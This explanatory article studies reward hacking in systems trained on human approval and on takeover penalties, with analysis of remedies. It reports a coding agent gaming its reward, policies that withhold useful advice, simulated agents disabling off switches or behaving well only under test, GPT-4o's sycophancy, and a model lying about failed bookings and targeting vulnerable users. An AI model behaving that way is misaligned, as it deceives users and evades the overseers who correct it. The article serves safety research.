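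Suppose a reward model overrates one in every 1,000 handover paths so badly that these paths score above every good one. (All figures in the examples here are invented.) If the software picks the highest-scoring of 10 random paths, it has about a 1% chance of picking an overrated one. With 1,000 paths, the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

### Three different failures

Sometimes the reward model predicts people's approval incorrectly. For example, the robot finds a path nobody has rated, the model scores it highly, and workers dislike it as soon as they see it. New ratings correct this error.

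In other cases the model predicts approval correctly, but people approve of poor work. Technicians may like a tool that recommends resetting an alarm because it stops the noise, even though the bearing that triggered it keeps wearing out. More ratings won't reveal the problem, so someone has to inspect the bearing.

A policy can also change how people behave. If an arm returns to its old path after every correction, workers may stop correcting it. A policy that workers have given up on correcting then receives fewer penalties than one they still correct.

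Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, even if the score was high only because of how engineers collected the data, so none of this requires the policy to have intentions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described such a case in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a coding agent that Cursor trains on users' reactions. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file. The team originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The team now counts those calls as bad examples.

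### A recommender that goes quiet

Suppose a repair tool earns 1 point when technicians accept a recommendation, loses 3 when they override it, and gets 0 when it recommends nothing. If technicians accept with probability p, a recommendation is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The plant has two kinds of fault:

| | Routine: clean a filter | Contentious: stop the line to replace a bearing that still runs |
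|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 600 | 100 |
| Technicians accept | 98% | 60% |
| Downtime avoided per accepted repair | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Average reward for recommending it | +0.92 | −0.60 |

At first the tool recommends both repairs. Technicians override 52 of 700 recommendations, or 7.4%, and the accepted repairs avoid 1,788 hours of downtime. After training, the tool makes no recommendations about bearings. The override rate falls to 2%, and the downtime avoided falls by two thirds, to 588 hours.

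The penalty for an override is the same whatever is at stake, so no single value suits both the bearing advice and the filter advice. If an unwanted recommendation wastes ten minutes, the bearing advice is worth giving even if technicians accept it only 1% of the time, whereas the filter advice needs an acceptance rate of about 14%.

None of the industrial studies described so far reports this happening in a working plant, though few of them measured the value of withheld advice. NPO, the data-centre tool, meets some of the conditions for it, because it favours display thresholds that lead to likes and few overrides. In simulation, Gaikwad and Doke found that the reward used to tune the thresholds could rise without better agreement with the simulated engineer. In the live network, repair times became shorter, which does not suggest that the tool had stopped giving useful advice.

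The closest documented cases come from programming tools. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how an autocomplete model was trained. In its simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to reject. That is a good result, although the count doesn't show whether the accepted suggestions were as useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that Copilot's training also began to optimise for how much accepted code programmers keep, to avoid the bias towards short suggestions mentioned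 earlier.

Composer's behaviour was closer to the bearing example. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it didn't write couldn't be penalised. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

### Fewer corrections without better behaviour

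An operator takes over only after noticing a problem, and only with a free hand. A policy penalised for takeovers can therefore increase its reward either by behaving better or by behaving badly when the operator is busy. Suppose a worker stops a rough movement 80% of the time while watching the arm, but 10% of the time with both hands inside a housing. If each stop carries a 1-point penalty, the expected penalty is 0.8 points in the first situation and 0.1 in the second. If rough movements save time and the reward counts speed, training will shift them to moments when the worker is unlikely to stop them.

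*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build stop and override mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends ways to redirect an agent without ending the whole job. On a robot arm, a separate stop circuit puts the stop mechanism outside the policy, which can't disable it. But the circuit works only if someone presses the button, so a policy can still gain by moving roughly when nobody can press it.

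### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for a way to interrupt a learning machine repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the interruptions have nothing to do with how valuable the boxes are.

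In a simplified version, each attempt ends after one box. Sorting a box earns 0.6, stepping outside earns 0, carrying a box in earns 1 and a shutdown earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Two standard algorithms value the step outside differently:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action taken

Q-learning gives the step a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 whether or not a shutdown follows, so the robot goes out. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which is a shutdown half the time, so the average value is 0.45 and the robot stays in to sort boxes.

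The proposed fix is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, and to learn as if interruptions would never happen again. Q-learning already does this. Sarsa does it too after a small change, so that it calculates the value with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa both learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions (Theorems 14 and 17).

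The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so during learning it must sometimes ignore a stop command. In one version, the probability of obeying after t steps is 1 − c/ln t. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share, but it never reaches zero, which rules the scheme out for an emergency stop. A plant would use a stop that always works and accept that the robot never learns what would have happened if it had not stopped.

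More fundamentally, the method assumes a correct reward function and protects only against interruptions that leave the reward unchanged. RLIF and GAINS put a penalty for takeovers into the reward itself, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid them. Making a robot ignore takeovers also conflicts with learning from them, because they are useful evidence about its behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safe, and how to handle scheduled stops, where a robot should put its part down before the break begins.

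Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four algorithms on small simulated tasks. In one task, a robot could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, as did an evolution strategy, a method that varies the whole policy and keeps the versions with the highest total reward.

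In another task, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made later movements erratic. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to its ability to act, so a robot trained this way might not protect a worn motor. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes train an algorithm to avoid damage without resisting interruption by recording damage as part of the environment and interruptions as changes to the action.

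Their third task shows that testing a policy in simulation before release can fail to reveal that it exploits a flaw in the reward. A supervisor simulated the robot's policy and stopped the real robot if the simulated one exploited the flaw. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that did the job properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning produced policies that attempted the exploit in both, so the supervisor kept stopping the robot. Q-learning received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour preferable because the flaw was obvious.

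### Language models trained on users' approval

The best evidence from a widely used product is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the announced release date. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and also changed memory and training data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

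The tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up rates, so the trial partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. A plant makes the same mistake if it trains a tool to avoid overrides and then uses the override rate to decide whether to keep the tool.

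Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of user feedback separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when told about it. After a few rounds of training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

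In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. The simulation assumed that those who did it would enjoy it and give better feedback afterwards, so the model learned to raise its score by encouraging users to do it. In a therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed little change.

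The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the drug scenario unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but not how often real users give such feedback. The problem may be worse with larger models, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user already believes.

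### What carries over to machines

The booking task resembles much industrial work because the users couldn't see the failure and gave feedback before its consequences appeared. A technician who approves a gearbox repair is often in the same position. The 2% result could also apply to systems that recognise individuals. A robot with separate settings for each worker might learn that one of them never complains, and use its roughest movements with that worker.

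Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, because people who need to get work done notice when it fails. This applies only to failures they can see. On a machine, a vibration sensor will show that a bearing is worn however pleased the technician is. Such sensors help less when the consequences take months to appear, and there is no comparable sensor for comfort.

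A robot arm also has fewer ways to persuade people than a chatbot. A recommendation tool may have more. NPO, for example, shows engineers an explanation with each recommendation. If a language model wrote such explanations and engineers trained it on likes, it could learn to make an unnecessary repair sound urgent.

### Which remedies help

Adding measured outcomes to the reward can correct the bearing example. If the reward also includes 0.1 points for each hour of downtime avoided, a bearing recommendation gains 0.6 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.2 points on average. Its total rises from −0.6 to +0.6, and the tool recommends the repair again. At 0.04 points an hour it would not recommend the repair, so someone has to decide how many points an avoided hour is worth. The tool also has to keep recommending some of these repairs, because the plant can't measure the benefit of repairs that nobody carries out.

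A designer can also limit the total penalty for takeovers. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, penalises the steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps, but only for the first few takeovers in each attempt. Suppose the last three steps before each takeover lose 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 points, and success earns 1. Without a cap, an attempt with ten takeovers would lose 1.75 points, so even if it succeeded it would score worse than doing nothing. If only the first three takeovers count, the loss is at most 0.525. Failed attempts are also penalised, so the robot cannot avoid penalties by doing nothing. Takeovers beyond the cap, however, carry no penalty.

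Res-HIL also keeps the robot close to a policy that engineers already trust. It freezes a policy learned from demonstrations and trains a second network to add corrections, which start at zero and are penalised more as they grow. On five tasks with a real arm, it outperformed both HIL-SERL and a similar method without human help after ten minutes of training. Removing the takeover penalties made training less efficient. The experiments measured task success but did not test whether the robot had learned to avoid human correction.

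Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested the same idea on a simulated lunar lander. A program intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, whereas their method, RIFT, landed. RIFT subtracts a penalty from the reward for departing from an earlier policy:

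reward = −(probability of intervention) − ω × (divergence from the earlier policy)

The constant ω sets the strength of the penalty. Among policies that avoid every intervention, RLIF does not favour those that land, but RIFT favours the actions that the earlier policy would probably have taken. RIFT worked well across ω values that varied by a factor of ten to 100, and it still worked when the supervisors, which were all programs, intervened late or by mistake. It barely improved an earlier policy that had itself learned only from interventions, because that policy contained no further information about the task.

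For a single decision, this kind of penalty makes the new probability of an action proportional to its old probability × exp(reward / ω). If the old repair tool recommended replacing the bearing 95% of the time, and the reward for doing so is still −0.6, the new tool recommends it 91% of the time with ω = 1 but only about 4% of the time with ω = 0.1. Staying close to the old policy limits both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit of a good one.

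Independent judges are another safeguard, if they stay independent. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from them, which was harder to detect. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy task but improved scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

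A plant could ask experienced technicians to review a random sample of cases, including those where the tool recommended nothing, and keep their verdicts out of training. Even then, the more versions engineers submit, the more likely a faulty one is to pass. If reviewers miss a particular fault 5% of the time and engineers submit 20 versions that all have it, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the reviews are independent.

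The last remedy is to act cautiously where the reward model is uncertain. Engineers can fit five reward models to different samples of the same feedback. Suppose all five score a familiar handover at about 6, but score a new one at 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2. The new handover has the higher average, 6.4, but a cautious system compares each handover's lowest score and keeps the familiar one. Zhang and colleagues use a related form of caution in GAINS, though it concerns uncertain returns rather than an uncertain reward model.

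This helps when the models disagree. In the bearing example, they would all correctly predict that technicians often reject the advice, so caution wouldn't restore it. Caution could even make the tool give the advice less often, because rarely given advice gets few responses and the models' scores for it remain uncertain.
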